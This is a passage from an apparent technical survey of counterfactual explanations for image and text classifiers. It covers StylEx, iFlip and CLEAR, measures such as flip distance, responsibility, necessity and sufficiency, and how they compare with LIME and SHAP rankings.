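Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, changed one attribute at a time. Their classifier detected smiles, and their generator made each image from a code of 128 numbers. To find the direction for an attribute such as heavy makeup, they took the codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, and trained a linear classifier on most of them to separate the two groups. They used the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, as the makeup direction. They kept the share of smiling people equal in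 both groups so that moving along this direction would not also add or remove a smile.

They then measured how often a move flips the label. With *y* = 1 for "smiling" and *y* = 0 for "not smiling", their classification sensitivity is

$$S(\mathbf d)=\mathbb E_z\big[\,y(G(z+\mathbf d))-y(G(z))\,\big]$$

where the average runs over many codes *z*. Flips in opposite directions cancel in this formula. Suppose the classifier labels 50 faces "smiling" and 50 "not smiling", and adding makeup flips 10 faces in each group. The sensitivity is zero, although 20 labels have changed. Denton and colleagues therefore also calculated a separate rate for each direction of flip, which here would be 10 out of 50, or 20 percent, both ways.

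If labels don't flip back as the move gets longer, the one-way rate at a given λ is the share of faces whose flip distance in that direction is at most λ. A curve of the rate against λ therefore shows how flip distances are distributed across the group.

The smile classifier was sensitive to several attributes that should not matter. In some examples, its label flipped when the generator changed the person's apparent age, makeup or stubble, although the mouth looked nearly the same. Sensitivity was greatest for faces whose scores were already near the threshold. On real photographs, the classifier had wrongly labeled 19.0 percent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3 percent of those without. That comparison can't separate the effect of makeup from other differences between the two groups of people. The edits isolate makeup better, but not completely, because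 the makeup direction sometimes also changed hair length or removed a beard.

### StylEx

Denton and colleagues could test only attributes for which they had labelled photographs. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) built StylEx, a system that looks for the attributes itself.

StylEx uses StyleGAN2, an image generator with internal numbers called *style coordinates*, each of which tends to control one visible property. An ordinary generator may not have learned the details that affect a particular classifier's output. Lang and colleagues therefore gave theirs the classifier's output as an extra input, and during training they penalised the generator whenever the classifier scored a reconstructed picture differently from the original.

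To find the attributes that push pictures towards "dog", for example, StylEx starts with pictures that the classifier labels "cat". It changes each coordinate in both directions in every picture and averages the effect on the "dog" score. The coordinate with the largest average effect becomes the first attribute. StylEx then removes the pictures in which this attribute had a large effect and repeats the process on the rest, so that the next attribute matters for different pictures.

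For a single picture, StylEx can either rank the attributes by their separate effects or combine them. To combine them, it makes the most effective change first, then the change that adds most to it, and so on until the label flips. Like SEDC, this search is greedy, so the resulting set may not be minimal. StylEx also doesn't look for the smallest sufficient move along each coordinate, so it finds flip sets but not flip distances.

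Lang and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures for each classifier and counted how many labels flipped after at most ten changes. They repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Labels flipped, ordinary generator | Labels flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
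| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Attaching the classifier made almost no difference for faces but a very large difference for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that 10 changes rarely flipped the label, but 40 changes flipped 94 percent of the labels.

A user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw animations of an attribute changing and had to pick out another animation of the same attribute. Depending on the classifier, they were right 92 to 98 percent of the time, and 65 to 91 percent of the time for attributes from an earlier method that selected coordinates in an ordinary StyleGAN2. The study measured only recognition, not how much the attributes affect the classifier's label. People identified the two methods' leaf attributes about equally well,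 yet changing the earlier method's attributes flipped only 14.6 percent of the leaf classifier's labels, compared with 91.2 percent for StylEx.

A different group of participants described in a few words what they saw changing. For the strongest attribute of the age classifier, all of them mentioned glasses. Liu and colleagues had found the same dependence on glasses with a different classifier and different photographs, and StylEx found it without anyone first listing them as an attribute.

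The system's original training code was missing, so the replication study *[Re] Explaining in Style* had to rewrite the training procedure. Another approach, *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, lets the user list attributes in words and reports how sensitive the classifier is to each, so it needs neither labelled photographs nor a search for coordinates.

### Newer image methods

Most newer methods are designed to produce more realistic images and flip the label more reliably. They usually move the whole latent code towards another label instead of changing one attribute, so they can't be used to answer the same question that Denton and colleagues studied.

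*Diffusion models* create pictures by removing noise in many small steps. To produce a counterfactual, a program can nudge each step towards the target label. Goldwasser and Hooker summarise such methods from 2022 to 2024 and object that none guarantees the desired score. A diffusion model's internal representation is also usually as large as the picture, so there is no compact code to search.

Their own method, Counterfactual Attacks, works on the short code of a generator called StyleGAN3. It repeats one update,

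$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

which moves the code along the gradient of the classifier's score *f*, with η setting the size of the step. To lower the score, it steps the other way. The program stops when the score reaches a target. For their classifiers of celebrity faces, Goldwasser and Hooker set the target at 0.75 or 0.25, although the label flips at 0.5. Anyone who wants the distance to the boundary should stop at 0.5.

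To say in words what has changed, they trained a predictor *g_a* for each labelled attribute *a* and compared its output before and after:

$$\phi_a=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\text{range of }a}$$

On average over 100 faces, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the attributes most associated with a move towards "young". These numbers describe how two pictures differ, but the classifier may not respond to every difference. Lipstick, for example, may have changed only because it usually goes with makeup in the generator's training photographs. To find out whether the classifier responds to lipstick, the analyst would have to change the lipstick alone.

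*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into codes for realistic pictures of a chosen class. Running the network backwards with the current label removes features typical of that class, and running it forwards with another label adds features typical of the new one. Small steps in both directions change the picture only slightly, and the program can check the label after each round. The method needs no gradient from the classifier, so even a person could supply the labels.

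On handwritten digits, 98.7 percent of Cao and colleagues' counterfactuals received the intended label, compared with 82.8 percent for a gradient search through codes and 94.2 percent for a generator that takes the label as an input. They also changed 1,024 generated faces from smiling to not smiling or the reverse, using a general-purpose image model in place of a human judge. The share of faces that received the intended label rose from 70.6 percent after five rounds to 99.3 percent after 20. Between those rounds, the average perceptual difference from the original picture rose from 0.149 to 0.180, on a scale where two randomly paired faces differ by 0.555.

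Another experiment, on photographs of galaxies, shows that pictures just past the boundary may not be good examples of their new class. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on a fifth of the available photographs, and it reached 81.1 percent accuracy. Adding its own counterfactuals to the training data lowered this to 79.7 percent, but accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when they first pushed the counterfactuals further into the new class. The pictures just past the boundary are still the right ones for measuring a flip distance, because they mark where the classifier changes its label, even if an astronomer would put the boundary elsewhere.

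Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, add an explicit penalty for improbable codes. They use a *normalizing flow*, a model that can calculate how probable a code is for a given class, which GANs and diffusion models can't do directly. Their program, PLACE, balances this probability against three other goals: reaching the new label, moving the code as little as possible, and keeping the picture visually similar.

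PLACE and two older methods, CLARITY and REVISE, flipped every label in a test on smiling faces. PLACE kept the pictures most similar to the originals, with a perceptual difference of 0.21, compared with 0.244 for CLARITY and 0.952 for REVISE. CLARITY made the smallest change by Euclidean distance. REVISE changed the faces too much to count as a small edit, but its codes received a slightly better probability score than those of PLACE, so a high probability under the flow does not guarantee a realistic picture. Lenkiewicz and colleagues left a comparison with diffusion methods to later work.

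Finding an unwanted cue is often the first step towards removing it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on such cues when training data are scarce and nearly all the examples contain the misleading cue. CFKD, which adds counterfactual pictures to the training data, improved the classifiers most consistently. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent test would be useful. Most of the other methods need to know which training pictures contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to identify those pictures with SpRAy, which groups heatmaps of the regions that influenced each decision, but it worked poorly with complex cues and very small groups. They did not test attribute edits as a way of finding the cues.

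### Letting a language model rewrite text

People wrote the first realistic counterfactuals for text. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, cite a project in which writing and checking one edited text took four to five minutes and cost about 80 cents. Many automatic methods instead find the words that most influence the label, blank them out and have a language model fill the gaps. For example, a program might blank out "fantastic" in "It is a fantastic moment", and the model might fill in "terrible". Other methods ask a large language model to rewrite the text so that a classifier will label it differently.

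A single request often fails. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present a program called iFlip that keeps trying:

1. A language model edits the text, aiming for a particular label.
2. The classifier labels the edited text. If the label is the intended one, the program stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives feedback and edits the text again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

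The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that influenced the classifier most, or a critique that the language model writes itself. The table compares FIZLE, which makes a single request, with iFlip using written critiques. In both cases, LLaMA3.3-70B edited the texts and a smaller language model, BERT, classified them. Similarity measures how close the edited text is in meaning to the original, with a maximum of 1.

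| Task | Labels flipped, FIZLE | Labels flipped, iFlip | Similarity, FIZLE | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| News, four topics | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| Logical relation between two sentences, editing the first | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.903 | 0.821 |
| Logical relation between two sentences, editing the second | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.929 | 0.861 |

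Repeated attempts flipped many more labels, but the edited texts were also less similar to the originals, except for film reviews. This is understandable for news, because turning a sports report into a business report means changing its subject.

In a user study, participants preferred iFlip's edits to those of two other programs, but only three people took part, and they rated edits of ten news articles.

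Each successful edit is known to flip the label, because the classifier has labelled the new text, but a smaller edit might also have flipped it. iFlip stops at the first edit that works, and a language model may have rewritten a whole sentence when changing one word would have been enough. As with the spam message, an analyst can shorten the edit by restoring the original wording piece by piece. If "dull and badly acted" has replaced "moving and well acted", restoring "well acted" might show that "dull" alone flips the review.

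### When the language model is also the classifier

A language model can classify a text and then generate an explanation of what would have changed its answer. A search can check that explanation. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and a step search finds that it approves the same application once the applicant's income is $15,000 higher. If the explanation says that an extra $10,000 would have been enough, it is false. With an extra $20,000 the label does flip, but a smaller increase would also have flipped it.

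A test therefore needs to measure what share of the stated edits flip the answer, and how much larger those edits are than the smallest edit the search can find that does so. Each edited application should go into a new conversation, because the model might otherwise repeat its prediction to stay consistent. If the model's answers vary between runs, the analyst also has to run each application several times and decide how many approvals count as a flip.

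The iFlip experiments used one model to edit the texts and another to classify them, so they don't test this ability. They do show that writing a fluent edit is much easier than predicting where a classifier's boundary lies. With a single request, the language model Qwen3-32B made small, readable changes to the news articles, but these changes flipped only 16.4 percent of BERT's labels.

### Distances without a unit

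Income is measured in dollars, but the numbers in a picture's code have no natural unit. A programmer could multiply one of these numbers by ten and have the generator divide it by ten before use. The pictures would stay the same, but every flip distance along that number would be ten times as long. Retraining the generator can also change the distances, even if the classifier stays the same.

Denton and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1, but this doesn't make the distances comparable, because the codes of real photographs can vary more along one direction than another. Suppose the codes have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the makeup direction and 0.3 along the age direction, and a smile classifier's label flips after a move of 0.4 along the makeup direction or 0.6 along the age direction. These moves are 4 and 2 standard deviations. The age change is much more ordinary, so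 by this measure the decision is more sensitive to age, even though the makeup move is shorter.

The analyst can also measure how much the image visibly changes. Goldwasser and Hooker's attribute predictors measure one attribute at a time, while perceptual measures assess the whole image by comparing a trained network's responses to the original and edited versions. Both require an additional model. For text, the number of changed words is easy to understand, but changing "good" to "excellent" counts the same as changing it to "awful". Similarity scores are sensitive to meaning, but a score of 0.5 has no everyday interpretation.

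Whatever the unit, the number should be reported with the saved images or texts from either side of the flip, so that readers can judge whether the change is large.

### Directions that change several attributes

In celebrity photographs, makeup, long hair and the absence of a beard often occur together. If a generator is trained on those photographs, moving along its makeup direction may change all three. Researchers call such attributes *entangled*. If the label flips, the classifier depends on at least one of the three, but not necessarily on makeup.

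Part of the overlap can be removed with geometry. If **a** and **b** are directions of length 1 for makeup and hair length, the adjusted makeup direction is

$$\mathbf a'=\mathbf a-(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b)\,\mathbf b$$

Moving the code by 1 along **a** also moves it by **a** · **b** along **b**. If that product is 0.6, subtracting 0.6 times **b** from **a** leaves a direction with no component along hair length. This direction has length 0.8, so the analyst has to rescale it to length 1 before comparing distances. The method works only as well as the two directions represent the attributes, so the analyst still has to check the edited pictures for changes in hair.

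Denton and colleagues propose showing people the original and edited faces and asking whether they see a difference in each of several attributes. The average answer for hair length measures how much the makeup direction changes it. They left this study for later and relied on their own inspection of the pictures. A further check is to change only the hair, by as much as the makeup edit changed it. If that also flips the label, the flip after the makeup edit is not evidence about makeup.

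Denton and colleagues found that making a face older often changed its hair colour or made it balder, which they considered appropriate. An analyst testing whether a classifier responds to age would let the hair turn grey, but one testing whether it responds to wrinkles would keep the hair colour fixed.

### What the generator adds or leaves out

A generator can reveal that a classifier depends on an attribute only if the generator can draw that attribute. The ordinary generator in the StylEx retina test produced only healthy eyes, so its edits flipped none of the labels. Someone who saw only this result could have concluded that no small set of visible attributes mattered to the classifier. A "no flip" result from a generator is therefore weaker evidence than one from a table, unless the analyst has confirmed that the generator can produce convincing images with both labels.

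Training the generator with the classifier solves that problem but may bring back an old one, because the training rewards any pattern that gives the reconstructed picture the right score. A faint pattern that only the classifier detects could do this as well as a visible sign of disease. Reassuringly, Lang and colleagues found that the main retinal attributes matched known signs of disease. However, their recognition test covered faces, leaves, cats and dogs but not retinas, where a layperson would find the changes hardest to judge.

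Reconstructing an image can introduce errors before any attribute is changed. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces in which reconstruction alone altered the profile, the eyes or the hair. In another example, the edited picture had much shorter hair, but the list of changes omitted this because hair length was not a labelled attribute.

The generator may also share the classifier's bias. If both learned from photographs in which older people wear glasses more often, the generator may add a few wrinkles whenever it adds glasses, and the wrinkles, rather than the glasses, may flip the label to "old". Photographs of the same people with and without glasses, taken in the same light, would show whether the classifier responds to the glasses themselves.

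## From flip distances to a feature's influence

The searches on the refused loan application produced one flip distance, four "no flip" entries and four minimal flip sets. Someone who asks which features influenced the decision usually expects a ranking, or one number per feature. Several formulas turn the search results into such numbers, but different formulas may rank different features first.

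### Ranking by flip distance

The simplest ranking puts the feature with the shortest flip distance first. To make larger numbers mean more influence, the analyst can score each feature as 1 divided by its flip distance and give 0 to any feature that never flips the label. Income then scores 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, and the other four features score 0.

Without the permitted ranges, the five numbers would be 0.67, 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17. Each is a feature's weight divided by the gap of 1.2, so for a weighted sum, ranking features by distance gives the same order as ranking them by weight. With the ranges, income comes first and the other four features tie, even though changing savings and debt repaid together can flip the label.

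### Responsibility

Chockler and Halpern proposed *responsibility* in 2004 as a general measure for causes, and Bertossi adapts it to classifiers. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flip set that contains it:

$$\rho_j=\max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{|S|}\;:\;S\text{ is a minimal flip set and } j\in S\Big\}$$

A feature that belongs to no minimal flip set has a responsibility of 0.

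| Feature | Smallest minimal flip set containing it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Income | 1 |
| Savings | Savings, debt | 1/2 |
| Debt repaid | Savings, debt | 1/2 |
| Years in job | Savings, years, late payment | 1/3 |
| Time since last late payment | Savings, years, late payment | 1/3 |

Debt repaid now ranks above years in job, although it would have to change further to flip the label alone. Its permitted range is wider, so changing it along with only one other feature is enough to flip the label.

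A feature's responsibility for a decision falls when other features would be enough for the same decision. The lender refuses anyone with an unpaid tax bill or an unverifiable address, so if an applicant has both faults, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the lender required both faults for a refusal, each would have a responsibility of 1. If an applicant had ten faults, each enough for a refusal, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. This reasonably measures how far removing one fault goes towards approval, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the ten mattered much.

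A feature's responsibility is also measured for a single instance, so it can vary between instances under the same classifier. In Bertossi's small classifier with three yes-or-no features, the second feature has a responsibility of 1 for the instance 0, 1, 1, and the other two have 0. For the instance 0, 0, 0, changing the first feature alone flips the label, so the first feature has a responsibility of 1.

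Responsibility ignores how far a feature must move. A feature that flips the label after a tiny change has a responsibility of 1, and so does one that has to move to the end of its range. Responsibility also ignores how many of a feature's values flip the label, and Bertossi describes a probabilistic version for features with more than two values. Calculating responsibility can be NP-hard even for a classifier that runs quickly, but searching single features, then pairs, then triples finds every responsibility of 1/3 or more. Any feature that appears in none of the sets found has a responsibility of at most 1/4.

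### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) borrows two ideas from the philosophy of causation. A feature's value is *necessary* for the label if changing it would change the label, and *sufficient* if it produces the label whatever values the other features take. Few features of a real classifier fully meet either condition, so Mothilal and colleagues measure how often each one holds.

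Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) calculate both scores directly in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*. They sweep one feature, as described earlier, and its *necessity score* is the share of tried changes that flip the label. If the analyst raises the loan applicant's income by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, six of the 20 changes lead to approval, so income's necessity score is 0.30. The other four features score 0.

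When the steps are very small and the label stays flipped after the first flip, the score depends only on the flip distance *d_j* and the limit *u_j* of a range that goes one way:

$$N_j\approx 1-\frac{d_j}{u_j}$$

For income this is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 0.25. If the bank allowed a rise of up to 3.0, the score would be 0.50 for the same classifier and applicant, so a necessity score should be reported with its range. A narrow band of approved rises also changes the score only slightly. With the classifier that approves rises of 0.5 to 0.7 as well as rises of 1.5 or more, the flip distance drops from 1.5 to 0.5, but the necessity score rises only from 0.25 to 0.35.

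To compute the *sufficiency score*, Chowdhury and colleagues take instances with the other label, set one feature to its value in the original instance, and count how many switch to the original label. Suppose the bank has approved four other people. The table gives their differences from the refused applicant, in standard deviations.

| Approved applicant | Differences from the refused applicant | Score | Score with her income | Score with her savings |
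|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income +2.0 | 0.4 | **−1.2** | 0.4 |
| B | Income +1.0, savings +2.0 | 0.6 | **−0.2** | **−0.4** |
| C | Income +0.5, savings +2.0, years +1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **−0.4** |
| D | Savings +3.0, debt repaid +1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **−0.9** |

Giving the four approved applicants her income turns two of the approvals into refusals, and giving them her savings instead turns three. Savings therefore has a higher sufficiency score than income, 0.75 against 0.50. Its necessity score is 0 because that score measures whether changing her savings could get her approved, and no permitted rise would. The sufficiency scores might be different with four other approved applicants.

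Mothilal and colleagues define sufficiency differently. They hold the feature at its original value, let a program change the other features, and subtract the share of successful counterfactuals from the share found when all features can change. By this definition, income has a sufficiency of 0 for the refused applicant, because savings and debt repaid can flip the label without it.

The lender example with two possible faults shows how much the measures can differ. The scores here are for one fault in an applicant who has both, and sufficiency follows Mothilal and colleagues' definition.

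| Rule | Responsibility | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fault is enough | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both faults needed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Sharing out one counterfactual

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with 1.4 deviations more in savings and 2.0 more in debt repaid. She may want to know how much each change contributes. Together they raise the score by 1.3, with 0.7 (54 percent) from savings and 0.6 (46 percent) from debt repaid.

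When features interact, a change's contribution depends on which changes came before it. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* offers two solutions. The greedy method makes the most effective change first, then the most effective remaining one, and credits each with the rise in the score at its turn. The other method, CounterShapley, averages over every possible order. For a counterfactual that changes a set *S* of *K* features, the value of change *i* is

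$$\varphi_i=\sum_{V\subseteq S\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|V|!\,(K-|V|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[f(V\cup\{i\})-f(V)\big]$$

where *f*(*V*) is the score after making only the changes in *V*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *V* come before *i*. Economists call the result a *Shapley value*, a way of dividing a team's earnings among its members.

With the earlier score −1 + *a* + *b* + 2*ab*, moving either feature by 1 raises the score from −1 to 0, and then moving the other raises it to 3. The greedy method gives 1 to whichever feature it happens to move first and 3 to the second. CounterShapley gives each feature 2. That seems fairer, since the two features play identical roles, but for a counterfactual with *K* changes it requires the score for all 2^*K* combinations. Three changes take eight calls to the classifier, and 20 take over a million.

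In the paper's example, a credit card applicant's score rises from 0.2 to 0.95 when salary and age both increase. CounterShapley attributes 53.3 percent of the rise to salary and 46.7 percent to age.

A cruder method is to collect many counterfactuals for the same instance and count how often each feature changes. Mothilal and colleagues use this count as an importance score. If the collection for the loan consists of the four minimal flip sets, income appears in one set and every other feature appears in two, so income ranks last even though it is the only feature that can flip the label alone. Giving each of the *c* features in a set 1/*c* instead of 1 corrects the order. Averaged over the four sets, the scores are then 0.25 for income, 0.21 each for savings and debt repaid, and 0.17 each for the other two.

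Counting also gives credit to changes that have no effect on the label. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every feature of the instance is 1. The classifier returns 1 if the first feature is 1 and either the second is 1 or the third and fourth are both 1. A counterfactual changes the first five features to 0, so counting gives credit to the fifth even though the classifier ignores it.

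| Feature | Equal share of the count | Shapley value, using labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 7/12 |
| Second | 1/5 | 3/12 |
| Third | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| Fourth | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| Fifth | 1/5 | 0 |

They prove that the two columns always agree if restoring any of the changed features would undo the flip. Removing unnecessary changes first therefore makes the equal shares match the Shapley values of the label. In their experiments, this removal also changed the feature rankings a great deal. They explained 1,000 predictions on each of three datasets, two about loans and one from a census, and compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings by frequency before and after the removal had correlations between 0.03 and 0.77. For rankings by Shapley values, which already assign zero to useless changes, the correlations were between 0.43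 and 0.84.

### Why LIME and SHAP can give another order

LIME and SHAP, the two most widely used methods of feature attribution, calculate a feature's importance from the classifier's score. LIME generates altered cases around the instance, gives nearer ones more weight, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the classifier's scores for these cases. It uses the fitted weights as the importance values. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the instance's score and the average score over a set of comparison cases, usually the training data, among the features. It treats a feature as absent by replacing its value with values from those cases.

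For a loan score that is a weighted sum, LIME should roughly recover the weights. SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average. Suppose an applicant is 0.5 deviations below average on income, 0.2 above on savings, 2.0 below on years in job, 1.0 below on debt repaid and 0.5 below on time since the last late payment.

| Feature | Responsibility | Necessity | LIME | SHAP |
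|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.30 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Years in job | 1/3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Debt repaid | 1/2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Time since last late payment | 1/3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The SHAP values add up to −1.5, the difference between her score of −1.2 and the average of 0.3. Years in job ranks first because she is so far below average on it. This ranking helps explain why her score is lower than other people's, but it is a poor guide to getting the loan. The permitted rise in years in job still leaves her score at −0.8, and the only pair of features that flips the label includes savings, which already counts in her favour and would have to rise further.

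Changing the threshold also affects some of these measures but not others. If the bank raises it from 0 to 0.5, income can no longer flip the label alone, so its responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 and its necessity score falls to 0. The LIME and SHAP values stay the same because the classifier's score has not changed.

SHAP can come closer to flip distances if the comparison cases are counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes this version and reports that it gave people better advice than existing attribution methods on three public datasets. With a single counterfactual as the comparison, it is equivalent to CounterShapley with the signs reversed. Albini and colleagues also replace the score with the label, which makes the values depend on the threshold.

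### Are highly ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal and colleagues tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third, using census records and LendingClub loans, with eight features each, and German credit records, with 20. They generated counterfactuals with two programs, DiCE and their own version of Wachter and colleagues' method, and asked for between one and eight different counterfactuals for each of 200 instances. To measure necessity, they let the programs change only one of the three features.

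On the German records, each of the top three features had a necessity of at most 50 percent, and often below 30. Changing only the features outside the top three flipped the label almost every time. On the LendingClub records, the dominant feature was a loan grade with seven levels, which LIME ranked first for 98 percent of instances and SHAP for 73 percent. Changing LIME's top feature alone nearly always produced one counterfactual, but the success rate fell when more were required.

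Both results look worse for LIME and SHAP than they are. The comparison on the German records is between one feature and 17 that can change together. A feature with seven levels has only six other values, so it can supply at most six of the eight different counterfactuals, even if every change flips the label. More usefully, lower-ranked features were generally less necessary, as one would hope. The exception was LIME's second feature on the census records, which was education for most people.

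Sufficiency was generally low, which is unsurprising because one feature is unlikely to guarantee the label when a classifier combines many. On the census and German records, the programs still found counterfactuals nearly 100 percent of the time with any one of the top three features held fixed. On the LendingClub records, the sufficiency of the top feature stayed below 20 percent with DiCE. It was higher with the other program when more than one counterfactual was requested, because that program often failed to find several different ones.

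A larger test used hospital records with 222 features. A neural network with two hidden layers, trained on about 252,000 emergency visits, predicted whether each patient would be admitted. Changing the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. For about 26 percent of the patients, that third feature was a nurse's rating of how urgent the case was. The average importance scores from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. LIME ranked the patients' complaints highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and DiCE's counterfactuals changed the nurses' assessments most often. Someone checking the network for unfair use of demographic data could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

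The frequency scores also need caution. On the German records, DiCE most often changed the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME had ranked 13th and 18th. Those features may be able to flip the label, but DiCE deliberately produces varied counterfactuals, and Albini and colleagues showed that a plain count can't distinguish necessary changes from useless ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran a similar test on 101 sites from a database of more than 200 where companies had drilled for oil or gas. Experts had graded the seismic evidence for each site in the database, giving 35 features, and the classifiers predicted whether drilling had succeeded. The researchers expected features ranked higher by LIME or SHAP to have higher necessity and sufficiency scores.

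| Classifier | Accuracy on test sites, all features | Does necessity favour LIME's first feature over its second? | The same for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Naive Bayes | 73.3% | No | No |
| Random forest | 75.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted vote of the three | 73.3% | No | No |

Sufficiency scores agreed well with SHAP's ranking for all four classifiers. This fits the view of Mothilal and colleagues that attribution methods come closer to measuring sufficiency, while counterfactuals measure necessity.

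The two failures are hardly independent, because naive Bayes holds five of the seven votes in the combined classifier. The test is also a weaker check on individual explanations than it could be. For each rank, Chowdhury and colleagues took the features that held it and averaged their necessity scores over the whole dataset, not just over the sites where they held that rank. The logistic regression had only seven features, and LIME ranked the same one first at 100 of the 101 sites, so the score for first place was almost entirely that feature's average.

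### The objection that counterfactuals "explain little"

All these measures rest on the assumption that knowing what would flip the label helps to explain it. White and Garcez (2021), who built CLEAR, accept in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that it helps, but argue that it falls far short of an explanation. They base their argument on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which explaining an event requires a general relationship that shows how the outcome depends on its causes, together with counterfactuals that follow from that relationship.

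White and Garcez return to the applicant who earns $32,000 and would have got the loan at $35,000. He still doesn't know whether his salary had any effect on the score below $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't know which of his other features mattered more. They point out that no physicist would accept a list of such cases in place of the equation behind them.

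The objection is strongest against a single counterfactual. A sweep would show how the score changes with salary, and a grid of salary and education would show the MBA's effect. But both produce long lists of results, and the analyst would need some rule connecting those results to predict an untried case.

White and Garcez's remedy is to fit an equation to the classifier's behaviour around the instance and publish it with the flips. The equation is an approximation and may be wrong, whereas anyone can check a flip against the classifier. An accurate equation can also be too complicated for a bank customer, so they suggest giving the full equation to data scientists and only the most influential features to customers.

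### Checking a local equation against the flips

White and d'Avila Garcez fit CLEAR's equation to artificial cases. By default, CLEAR generates 50,000 and keeps about 200 that lie near the instance, in equal numbers below, around and above the decision boundary. The equation must match the classifier's prediction for the instance exactly, and it may include squares and products of features. CLEAR then uses the equation to estimate where each flip occurs. The *fidelity error* is the difference between this estimate and the flip that CLEAR's search found.

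For the diabetes patient with a probability of 0.69, the equation predicts the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the probability *p* is 0.5. Apart from glucose, only blood pressure appears in it. With the patient's blood pressure filled in, it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-0.04+1.73\,G-0.31\,G^2$$

where *G* is standardised glucose. (The paper prints the squared term with a plus sign in one place, but only the minus sign gives 0.69.) The patient's value is 0.537, which makes the right-hand side 0.80 and the probability 0.69.

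To estimate where the label flips, CLEAR sets the right-hand side to 0 and solves for *G*. The solution nearer to the patient's value of 0.537 is 0.025, or 0.023 with the rounded numbers printed here. The estimated change is 0.025 − 0.537 = −0.512. The search found that glucose must actually change by −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045.

The equation did less well for the patient with a probability of 0.72:

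| Feature | Actual flip distance | Distance estimated from the equation | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Glucose | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Body mass index | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.17 |

Comparing the three estimates with the search results shows that all are too short and that they rank glucose first instead of age. A categorical feature has no distance to estimate, so CLEAR compares probabilities. In a census example, changing a person's status to married raised the predicted probability of a high income from 0.26 to 0.57, while the equation's estimate was 0.61.

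White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME by measuring the share of flips with a fidelity error below 0.25. They explained 100 instances from each of five datasets and repeated each experiment 20 times.

| | Census income | Iris flowers | Diabetes | Credit card default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, flips not used in fitting | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, flips used in fitting | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |
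| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |

The first row is the fairer comparison with LIME. In the second, CLEAR added the flips to its data with ten times the normal weight, so the test partly measures how well the equation reproduces points it was already given. Even the first row favours CLEAR, because LIME's designers did not intend its weights to locate the boundary. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that a satisfactory explanation should be able to locate it. They also adjusted the settings to help LIME.

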